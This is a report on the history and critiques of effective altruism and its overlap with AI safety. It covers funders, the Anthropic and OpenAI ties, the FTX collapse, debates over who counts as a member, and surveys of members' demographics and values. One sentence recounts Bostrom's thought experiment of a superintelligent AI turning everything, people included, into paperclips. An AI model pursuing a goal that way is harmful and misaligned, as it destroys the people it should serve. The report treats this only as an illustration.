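# Critiques of effective altruism's identity and its overlap with AI safety

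## Effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety: where they came from

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to help others most, and the movement that grew up around it in the late 2000s. Its members give to charity, choose careers and do research, focusing mostly on global poverty, farm animals and threats to humanity's survival. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. This report focuses on catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Effective altruists helped to found, fund and staff the field, but the worry about such catastrophes came from an older, separate circle. That circle also produced the rationalist community, a network of people who met through blogs about how to reason better.

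Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers started from different questions, but they have shared donors, houses and conferences for well over a decade. Critics often treat them as one group, and this overlap partly justifies that.

### Charity and distant strangers

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer supplied EA's founding argument in a 1972 essay, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". He argued that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so a child dying ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us.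 He concluded that people in rich countries ought to give much more than they do, because they could prevent a great deal of suffering abroad by giving up things that matter far less.

That argument is a reason to give, but it doesn't settle where. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, has been one of GiveWell's top charities for over 15 years, according to *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by an early member who has since turned against much of the movement.

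In Oxford, meanwhile, the philosopher Toby Ord had decided as a graduate student to give away most of what he would earn over his life. He and fellow philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 and asked others to pledge 10% of their income to the most effective charities. According to *History of effective altruism*, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd widened the focus from donations to careers by starting 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the approximate number of hours in a working life.

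Both groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed a legal parent organisation. Seventeen people voted on its name in December 2011. Some had favoured "rational altruism" or "strategic altruism", but "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. The organisers hadn't intended the new body to have a public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the worry about AI

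Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to believe that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. Researchers now call it alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

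Few people took the problem seriously, and Yudkowsky set out to build an audience that would. From 2006 he wrote a long series of posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, which opened in 2009. His readers became the rationalist community. They study probability theory and human biases, hoping to form truer beliefs and act on them more successfully. Many settled in the San Francisco Bay Area, often in shared houses. Another blog, Slate Star Codex, brought in more readers from 2013, as did Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A 2013 survey found that a quarter of LessWrong's users had discovered the site through the fan fiction.

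Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the worry its academic vocabulary. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. By this definition, a worldwide tyranny that could never end might count even if nobody died, but a war that killed billions would not count if the survivors were able to rebuild. Bostrom also popularised the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore converts everything, including people, into paperclips. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that any delay in colonising space forgoes an immense number of happy lives. According to *History of EA*, that paper influenced longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

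The earliest known use of the phrase "effective altruism" comes from the rationalist and AI safety side of this history. In January 2003, a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list, wrote that giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation was commendable, but that some less emotionally satisfying uses of the money would do more good. The contributor's best example was work on the Singularity, the expected arrival of minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in 2007, though he has declined credit for coining it. There is no sign that the Oxford voters borrowed the term, but it can't be ruled out because some of them read LessWrong.

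### A slow introduction

GiveWell's supporters kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute. In mid-2010 it told them that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell, 2010). Karnofsky added that he was open to changing his mind and would attend the Singularity Summit, an annual conference the institute had co-founded. Nick Beckstead, one of the readers who commented, had a lot of questions about existential risk. Seven years later he handled a large grant to the institute.

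Karnofsky set out his doubts at length on LessWrong in 2012. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the institute built a superintelligent AI with a goal it had proved to be friendly and a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof. He argued that a small error anywhere would be enough to cause disaster, and nobody could test the theory first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, a "tool" that works out the options and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes, without acting on them. And he found the institute's scenario too specific to be likely. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

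The charity evaluators argued with the rationalists in public for years about the rationalists' fears, rather than simply absorbing them, and the arguing brought the two sides together. By January 2014 they were meeting at the same events. That month, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) compared their positions in *Conversation on existential risk*. Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's views came from the Effective Altruism Summit, an early conference of the movement. Karnofsky said he cared about global catastrophes in general and saw no need to distinguish sharply between existential ones and the rest.

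Two years later he had moved much further. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk and the EA community among the three. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, perhaps the tool idea. Then he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico. Many of the people he cited came from mainstream machine learning, outside either movement, which counts against the suspicion that his social circle won him over.

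### Money and careers move into AI

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because he helped to direct a fortune. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth. Their main adviser, Coefficient Giving, began as a project inside GiveWell, became independent as Open Philanthropy, and took its current name in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had given over $4 billion through it and that it had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. It chooses causes by their importance, how few others fund them, and how much progress more money would bring. In 2016 it judged that AI risk did well on all three criteria and made it a major priority, as it explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

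The best-known result is a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, was to oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, the organisations building it would matter far more than those that only studied its risks, and that a safety-minded funder should have a place inside one. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us". In EA usage, "value-aligned" describes people who share the movement's aims and ways of thinking, and does not refer to AI alignment.

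Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It considered the existing informal relationships between the two staffs an advantage because they would help the organisations talk productively. Later that year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million, also over three years, for MIRI, which had been the first to warn about advanced AI. That was one-eighth of the grant to OpenAI, which was building such AI.

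At the beginning of 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic, an AI company whose stated purpose centres on safety research. Anthropic (2021) announced a first major funding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, with Moskovitz taking part. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had argued the Singularity Institute's side against Karnofsky in 2011. The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million, and Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as its lead investor. People with strong links to EA thus led both of the company's first large rounds, as investors who stood to profit. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites *Time* magazine's finding that the early staff also had deep EA ties. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, later went to work there.

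Bankman-Fried worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 before founding Alameda Research, a trading firm, and then the exchange FTX. He became the movement's most famous donor, and in 2021 he set up a foundation that gave to many EA organisations. In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use their deposits. FTX went bankrupt and the foundation shut down. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Two of his deputies who had also invested in the Anthropic round, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty.

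The scandal did not slow the turn towards AI for long. 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while still advising people on many others. In March 2025 it narrowed its work to focus more on AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said the main reason was that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. The organisation said it would do less to build the EA community and little or nothing to investigate careers unrelated to AI. It said its values had not changed and that it was applying the same principles to a changing world.

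Grants have grown even faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected the 2026 total to pass $1 billion, including $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution. It committed more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025.

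Early members who joined to fight poverty often describe this as abandonment. *The sad decline of effective altruism* argues that the movement has largely dropped the global poor. That is close to true of careers advice, at least at 80,000 Hours, but not of funding. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* notes that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's spending on programmes such as malaria nets is therefore similar in scale to its spending on AI safety. The funder described the increase as a one-off surge, so later years could look different.

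### AI safety now, and the charge against it

Today AI companies do much of the research on AI safety. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR do a good deal more, alongside university groups and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Donors with EA ties dominate the funding of work outside the companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, although they account for only a small part of what the world spends on global health. (Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.)

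AI safety organizations disagree about whether to keep developing AI. MIRI now believes its own efforts failed and wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Some of Anthropic's early backers also gave to MIRI's cause, but Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world.

Critics have looked at this shared history and drawn a composite portrait from it. It comes down to four claims:

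- The movement is insular. Its members recruit from, listen to and check their work with people already inside it.
- It prizes high intelligence, both in the people it seeks out and in its picture of what will shape the future.
- It keeps widening its moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count, from distant strangers to animals, future people and perhaps digital minds.
- It has unusual time preferences, and gives the distant future far more weight than most people do.

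Each claim needs to be tested separately for effective altruists and for people who work on AI safety, because groups with the same funder may not have the same character. Even if a claim is true, the trait it describes may not be a fault. Singer, for example, would have seen the trait in the third claim as a virtue.

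## Who counts as an effective altruist

All four charges are about a movement that keeps no membership roll. Effective altruism issues no cards, and the pledge to give away 10% of one's income is optional. Anyone who says that effective altruists are insular, or obsessed with intelligence, has therefore already decided whom to count. Writers on the subject use at least four tests, often without saying which:

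- **Label.** The person calls themselves an effective altruist.
- **Belief.** The person holds the movement's characteristic views, such as that we should compare ways of helping by how much good they do, and that a stranger's welfare matters as much as a neighbour's.
- **Money.** The person's salary, grant or company depends on donors with ties to EA.
- **Network.** The person's friends, colleagues and housemates are effective altruists.

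William MacAskill passes all four. Further from the centre, the tests give different answers.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, are the hard case with the most at stake, since officials in the Trump administration now use "effective altruism" as a term of abuse for people who want AI development to slow down. Scribner reports that neither has identified as an effective altruist, so they fail the label test. They easily pass the network test, because Dario advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela. The money test is less clear. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all put large sums into Anthropic, but they were buying shares, and investors hoping for a profit are not quite patrons. Belief is the hardest to judge, because many effective altruists would endorse Dario's warnings about catastrophe, but so would some machine learning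 researchers who have never been involved in EA.

A hypothetical researcher works at an alignment institute that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving. She thinks it is wrong to rank charities by lives saved per dollar. She gives to her local hospice, and she works on alignment because she is frightened for her own children. She has never called herself an effective altruist and would be annoyed if a journalist did. She meets the money test but not the tests of label and belief. Whether she belongs to the network probably depends on how much she socializes with her colleagues.

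Another case is Bill Gates, who gives on a vast scale and cares about measured results but stays out of the movement's social life. Many people give a tenth of their income to malaria charities and call themselves effective altruists but have never met another one.

| | Label | Belief | Money | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | No | Partly, at least on AI risk | As investment | Yes |
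| Invented researcher | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Bill Gates | Not publicly | Largely | No | No |
| Solitary malaria donor | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The right test for who counts as an effective altruist depends on the criticism. The invented researcher is evidence for the complaint that a few donors steer AI safety research, whatever she thinks of moral philosophy, but not for complaints about what effective altruists believe. Critics go wrong when they count people by one test and blame them by another, for instance by listing everyone who has taken Open Philanthropy's money and then attributing longtermism to all of them. Defenders can make a similar mistake by claiming every success of evidence-based charity for EA because the beliefs match, then disowning Bankman-Fried because his conduct did not match those beliefs.

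### Declining the label

People who share EA's ideas, friends or funders but decline the name often call themselves "EA-adjacent". Critics tend to see this as evasion, and sometimes it may be. But declining the label is weak evidence either way, because a well-known member recommended doing so long before the label became embarrassing.

Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, argued against the label "effective altruist" in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014). She wrote that feminism and secularism are answers to questions, whereas effective altruism is a question: how can I do the most good with the resources I have? She considered malaria nets and cash transfers the best guesses at the time, which supporters should drop if the evidence changed. She also thought "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a claim to be both selfless and good at it, while "I am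 a feminist" reports an opinion. She found even the movement's name "slightly impudent", since it implies that other people's altruism doesn't work. She suggested alternatives such as "aspiring effective altruist". One reader replied that they already tried to avoid the term "effective altruist" in material for the general public.

On Toner's account, the only requirement for being an effective altruist is honestly trying to work out how to do the most good. Even Nathan Robinson would qualify, though he wrote one of the harshest attacks on the movement, *Defective Altruism* (Current Affairs, 2022). He shares the wish to make the world better, and he has concluded that the best way to do it is to replace capitalist institutions. He grants that someone could hold that view as a "socialist Effective Altruist".

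Robinson and Toner also agree, more or less, about the name. Robinson calls it self-righteous and says that whoever adopts it takes on "being better than other people" as an identity. (He notes that the founders' placeholder name was "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders", apparently as a joke.) They disagree about what the name refers to. Robinson separates the premises, which are to care about others and check that your help works, from the "actually-existing" movement of particular intellectuals, organisations and discussion groups, and he objects to the movement. The philosopher Brian Berkey has answered such critics by pointing out that they rely on EA's own premises, so their complaint belongs to a debate within EA. Robinson accepts the logic but says it doesn't help the movement much. He is right, because if every good objection to effective altruism counts as a contribution to it, no objection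 could count against the people and organisations that use the name.

Toner's question of how to do the most good isn't neutral, either. It assumes that we can compare different goods and that more is better. A Marxist might ask which institutions cause suffering and how to dismantle them, and a follower of Kant might ask what we owe to one another. Under Toner's post, one commenter proposed adding a method to the question: roughly equal concern for everyone, some weight for animals, an open comparison of all the options, humility, and a reliance on evidence. Toner agreed, and said she had only meant to change how people felt about the term, not to define it formally. With those additions, a person can reject EA, as the invented researcher does, but it is also harder to say that EA isn't an ideology. In *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* (2022), a writer who identified as EA-adjacent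 described a year of close contact with the movement. Many members said they wanted EA to be a question, but the writer had mostly found "a community based around ideology".

### DeBoer's shell game and Alexander's reply

The essayist Freddie deBoer thinks that this vagueness is how the movement wins arguments. Shortly after Bankman-Fried's conviction, deBoer, in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, set out a charge that runs roughly as follows:

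1. Effective altruists define their project as finding out how to do good well.
2. Everyone who sincerely gives to charity already wants that, so the definition picks nobody out.
3. What does pick effective altruists out is a set of stranger concerns, such as AI apocalypse, the sentience of termites, and whether to drive predators to extinction to spare their prey.
4. Those concerns are mistaken or repugnant.
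5. So whatever is good in EA doesn't need EA, and whatever is special to EA isn't good.

DeBoer recommends continuing to provide malaria nets but dropping the philosophy. He anticipates the objection that he has singled out eccentrics, and replies that the project is "a machine for attracting nuts".

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex), replied in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* (2023). He mainly attacks the second step, arguing that nearly everyone endorses the goal but hardly anyone acts on it. By his off-the-cuff definition, effective altruists either give away a fixed and considered share of their income, or work in a charitable field. They also think about which causes matter most as seriously as a hedge fund manager thinks about stocks, preferably with some arithmetic, and the third condition is that they actually do these things.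 Alexander guesses that fewer than a tenth of people meet the first condition and fewer than a tenth of those meet the second, which would leave under 1% of the population even before the third.

Alexander compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous. Many alcoholics want to stop drinking, but only some join a group that makes stopping easier. He doubts he would give much if he hadn't taken the 10% pledge, and calls himself "a terrible vegetarian" who does better because his friends don't serve him meat. When people tell him they hate EA's interest in AI and would prefer mosquito nets, he asks whether they donate to mosquito nets, and they almost never do.

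This is a good answer to the second step. A goal can be banal even though few people pursue it, as one of deBoer's readers pointed out by comparing EA to evidence-based medicine, which also sounds too obvious to need a name. Alexander has less to say against the conclusion. He admits that religions and political groups have their own ways of getting people to do good, so a person could take the pledge and consult GiveWell without joining anything. He defends the strange concerns by pointing out that if you remove the parts of any movement that everybody likes, the parts that many people don't like will remain. That is true, but it doesn't show that those parts are worth having. To show that, he needs his further claim that people who do the calculations seriously will find the case for preventing extinction at least somewhat compelling.

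DeBoer and Alexander disagree in large part because they count different people as effective altruists. DeBoer judges by membership in the social network. When readers urged him to ignore the weirdos, he replied that in EA spaces the weirdos "are the movement". Alexander judges by belief and practice, though he concedes that EA is both a philosophy and a social cluster. He leans towards counting Gates as an effective altruist, but admits that this answer would mislead without an explanation. He would ideally use "Systematic Altruism" for the practice and a much longer name for the network of people who took it up because of Toby Ord, MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, but he thinks it is too late to rebrand.

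### Public and inner versions

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) that the ambiguity is deliberate. In her account, the movement's leaders have run two versions of EA under one name since the beginning. The public version is about global poverty, while the core version is about AI, existential risk and the transhumanist hope of using technology to transcend human limits. She spent four years observing the movement's online forums without taking part, collected over 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them.

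In her account, the same words mean different things in the public and core versions of effective altruism. To the public, "impartiality" means that a child in sub-Saharan Africa matters as much as a child next door, while core members use it to mean that people born in a million years matter as much as people alive now. "Evidence and reason" can mean randomised trials or multiplying guessed probabilities by enormous stakes. The recipients of charity also differ, with donors to the public version helping the very poor and donors to the core version often funding effective altruists, including students at elite universities.

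Some of her evidence is strong. The Centre for Effective Altruism itself used the phrase "public-facing" for the poverty material. It sorted people into circles (audience, followers, participants, contributors, core and leadership) and described these as a funnel, hoping to move as many people as possible to the core. MacAskill wrote with approval in 2012 that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animals and are often won over to existential risk. Ten years later, while promoting a book on longtermism, he said that the idea of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of EA groups in Switzerland and Germany, said that his fundraising organisation put the long-term future first, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

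It is less certain that this amounts to a strategy. People who join because of poverty and later come to worry about AI may have been recruited by stealth, but they may also have been honestly persuaded. Gleiberman quotes one member who took several years to come round and "never felt duped". Interviews, especially with people who had left, might have helped to distinguish the two, but she chose not to hold any because she expected guarded answers. She had some reason to expect them, since the Centre advises members to consult it before they talk to journalists. Her thesis also fits Oxford better than GiveWell. Karnofsky spent years arguing in public against the Singularity Institute, which would be odd if he were protecting an inner doctrine about AI. And Coefficient Giving probably would not have committed $1 billion to GiveWell's programmes in 2026 if poverty were only a means of recruitment.

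The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) suggests a milder reading. He asks whether effective altruism is "esoteric", which in ethics usually describes a view that would do better by its own standards if people didn't openly teach it or live by it. He hypothesizes that it partly is, because someone who wants to do the most good will often do better by pursuing nearer aims than by constantly thinking about the ultimate one. He adds that this is an empirical question he can't fully settle. Members of such a movement would speak differently among themselves than in public, even if nobody had set out to mislead.

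Gleiberman defines membership by how central the movement is to a person's life. She reserves "EAs" for people whose careers or identities are bound up with it. Everyone else who likes the philosophy is a "grassroots effective altruist", only partly inside the movement. By this test the solitary malaria donor doesn't fully belong, although they may be the only person in the table who uses the label. Gleiberman also accepts that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good, and that some deeply committed members know about the interest in AI and still put poverty first. She deserves credit for mentioning those members, since they are hard to fit into her division between public and core.

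### TESCREAL

Other critics think that "effective altruism" is too small a target. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, and DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, spells it out:

- **Transhumanism**, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the late 1980s that expected progress without limit.
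- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that machines smarter than people are coming and that we should work to make their arrival go well.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form the hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism**, in the sense of the LessWrong community.
- **Effective altruism.**
- **Longtermism.**

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, share founders, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that together they supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence.

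Part of the claim about shared founders is well documented. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were transhumanists before EA existed. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, Gleiberman notes, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. Pablo Stafforini, later a research assistant to MacAskill, had founded the Argentine chapter of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003. But EA has other origins. Peter Singer's essay on famine does not draw on transhumanism, and GiveWell's founders were hedge fund employees who had questions about charities. Even where EA does have transhumanist origins, we can't infer from them what effective altruists believe.

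The main objection to the "TESCREAL" label is that it bundles different philosophies into one movement. Ozy Brennan makes this complaint in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, written for a magazine with EA ties, and questions whether the label is informative. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist. Others object that some of the seven philosophies contradict one another. The label also covers both the people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and many of those who want to stop them. Gebru and Torres reply that both camps expect AI to bring either utopia or extinction and argue about little else.

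"TESCREAList" works badly as a way of classifying individuals because it is hard to show that the word doesn't apply to someone. Gebru and Torres apply it to people who, in their judgement, subscribe to or appear to endorse "any or all" of seven ideologies. Someone who gives to malaria charities on their own qualifies through effective altruism, perhaps without having heard of the other six. Denying any connection doesn't help much, because many people in AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, according to a summary of the paper by Globaia, a Canadian science-education group. The same summary says that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. Read that way, TESCREAL is a claim about intellectual history that can be checked one ideology at a time.

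### The "EA formation"

In *EA Safety*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) proposes no longer defining the group by membership, and calls arguments about who belongs "scholastic". He instead describes an "EA formation" that includes effective altruism proper, rationalists, longtermists, philanthropists, people who study existential risk or work on AI safety and policy, and part of the industry that builds the most advanced AI. He cares about who "has been formed by a recognizable complex of ideas and methods" and has made those ideas into a philosophy of action.

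This test handles the earlier cases rather well. It makes the Amodeis' refusal of the label irrelevant, as Rao no doubt intends. The hypothetical researcher doesn't count as an effective altruist, because a grant doesn't shape anyone's thinking. Some people who have spent years near the movement don't count either, because the test requires both that the ideas shaped a person and that the person acts on them.

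Rao has written alongside the rationalists for almost twenty years, has published some of their work on his blog, Ribbonfarm, and is friends with several insiders. Alexander once put Ribbonfarm on a map of the rationalist world. Yet Rao says he doesn't accept the community's foundational ideas, so he has been exposed to those ideas but not shaped by them. Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, is harder to classify. The ideas plainly shaped Torres, but Torres now acts against them and so presumably no longer counts as an effective altruist.

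Rao's approach requires knowing how people came to their views. If two researchers hold the same view of AI risk, but one picked it up on LessWrong and the other from a career in machine learning, only the first belongs to the formation. Evidence that someone reached their views by another route, or would set different priorities given the same facts, should count against including them. Karnofsky published his reasons for changing his mind about AI, and they suggest that both the movement and mainstream researchers influenced him. Few people leave such a detailed record. For the Amodeis, a critic would have to show which of their decisions came from EA's ideas and which any founder of an AI company might have made.

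## How much the two communities overlap, and how their members differ

Surveys of a few thousand people, covering who they are and what they care about, allow a rough comparison of effective altruists with people who work on AI safety.

### Who answered the surveys

The larger data set is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities has data from going back to 2014. The 2024 survey had 2,078 self-selected respondents. Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, can't say how well they represent the movement, because nobody knows the movement's make-up, but it suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. People who donate to malaria charities on their own, for example, may well not hear of the survey.

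Of those who answered in 2024, 68.8% were men and 75% were white. Their median age was 31. Politically, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, and most of the rest were centrist or libertarian. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. Critics who describe the movement's members as highly educated are therefore right, at least about survey respondents.

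The movement's membership is also slowly changing. The median age was 25 in 2014, and the white share was 88.5% in 2017. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

About 40% fewer people took part in the 2024 survey than in 2022, and one reader suspected that left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals. Rethink Priorities checked by looking for the same people in both years. It could not find 77% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 in the 2024 data, but it could not find 74% of the centrists either, so left-wingers were only slightly more likely to have dropped out. More than a quarter of the left-wingers it did find had moved to the centre-left.

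AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, ran two smaller surveys in early 2024. About 125 people took the one for alignment researchers, and about 250 took the one for effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) compares the two groups. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had current grant funding, and effective altruists were eligible if they spent more than five hours a week working on a particular cause.

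That bar excluded some very committed people. One reader commented on AE Studio's *Survey for EAs* (2024), the post inviting effective altruists to take part, that they gave away everything they earned above a cap and volunteered for an animal charity, yet did not qualify as "actively involved". AE Studio replied that it had wanted an unambiguous cutoff and would still count such people's answers. It probably counted quite a few, since it made only 164 donations on behalf of its roughly 250 effective altruists. The others may have fallen short of five hours a week, or answered after 9 March, when the company stopped paying for new responses.

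Readers were more doubtful about the alignment sample. One had started the survey but gave up after finding it long and poorly worded, and expected the people who finished it to be mostly junior. Another wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher, and had taken the survey partly to earn $40 for AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey.

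AE Studio answered that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with AI Safety Camp, that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing it for over a year. It also listed the respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, though one respondent was enough to put an employer on the list. This is a fair reply to the charge that the respondents were all beginners. Some answers did vary with seniority. The reader from the camp found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

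AE Studio's sample of 125 may have included between a fifth and two-fifths of technical AI safety researchers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety employed the equivalent of about 300 full-time people in 2022 and about 600 in September 2025. The true share is probably lower, because those estimates cover organisations known for AI safety and, as an academic in the field objected, miss many people who do similar work elsewhere.

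### Gender and politics

| | EA Survey, 2024 | AE Studio's effective altruists, early 2024 | AE Studio's alignment researchers, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | About 250 | About 125 |
| Men | 69% | 60% | 84% |
| Men for each woman | 2.6 | About 2 | About 9 |
| Age | Median 31 | Mostly over 30 | Mostly under 30 |
| Left-leaning or progressive | 70% | About 80% | About 55% |

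The gender gap is the most striking difference between effective altruists and alignment researchers, but it may already be out of date. AE Studio's sample of 125 had about nine men for every woman, so it included only about a dozen women. AE Studio reported that the women were slightly less inclined than the men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, but a dozen people is too few to support much of a conclusion.

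Newer figures come from MATS, a research fellowship that is one of the main ways into the field. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, MATS reported four men for each woman among its winter 2023–24 fellows, and twelve for each woman among their mentors. Its applicants have since become more balanced. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) counts 918 men and 430 women among applicants for summer 2026, or about two to one. Mentors judged 76 of the men and 30 of the women good enough to take on.

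So newcomers to AI safety now have roughly the same gender balance as effective altruists. But MATS also trains people for policy work, so technical alignment alone could still be much more male than the totals suggest. Among applicants for two MATS cohorts in 2024 and early 2025, interest in AI governance skewed most female, and interest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, skewed most male. The gender ratio among senior people is also likely to change more slowly than the ratio among applicants.

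The alignment researchers were less uniformly progressive than the effective altruists, mostly because a larger share of them chose a label that was neither progressive nor conservative, or wrote in their own. Only four of them called themselves conservatives, as did two of the effective altruists.

### Personality and moral values

AE Studio measured personality with the "Big Five", the model psychologists use most. It covers openness (interest in new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion (being outgoing and energetic), agreeableness (being cooperative and warm) and neuroticism (being prone to negative emotions). The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on agreeableness and conscientiousness, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. The alignment researchers scored slightly higher on openness, but that difference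 could easily be due to chance.

For moral values, AE Studio used a questionnaire that sorts people's judgements along three scales:

- **Traditionalism** is respect for authority, loyalty and custom.
- **Compassion** is concern for the vulnerable and for treating people according to need.
- **Liberty** is attachment to personal freedom and private wealth, and resistance to government control.

Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, though effective altruists scored higher on compassion and varied less. Scores on liberty varied widely in both groups, but alignment researchers leaned towards it and effective altruists leaned away. Over 60% of the alignment researchers sampled supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown in AI development, contrary to one reader's suggestion that the group's leaning towards liberty explained why so many of them oppose a pause. However,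 a researcher's liberty score was the best single predictor of their answer.

These results fit a familiar contrast between compassionate charity workers and freedom-loving engineers, which is a reason to check them. AE Studio compared the two groups' raw scores, and the EA sample had far more women. Women tend to score higher than men on agreeableness and measures of empathy, so the gender difference may explain some of the gap in compassion and agreeableness. Comparing only the men in each group would be a simple test of this, and AE Studio has released the data needed to do it.

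AE Studio's comparisons with the general public are weaker still. It found both groups more neurotic than average. But when Rethink Priorities compared the 1,602 people who answered personality questions in the 2018 EA Survey with members of the public of the same sex and age, the men were less neurotic than other men. The two surveys also produced different results for how agreeable effective altruists are. The 2018 questionnaire included the item "critical, quarrelsome", and AE Studio's had no such item. Many effective altruists in 2018 described themselves as sympathetic and warm and also as quarrelsome.

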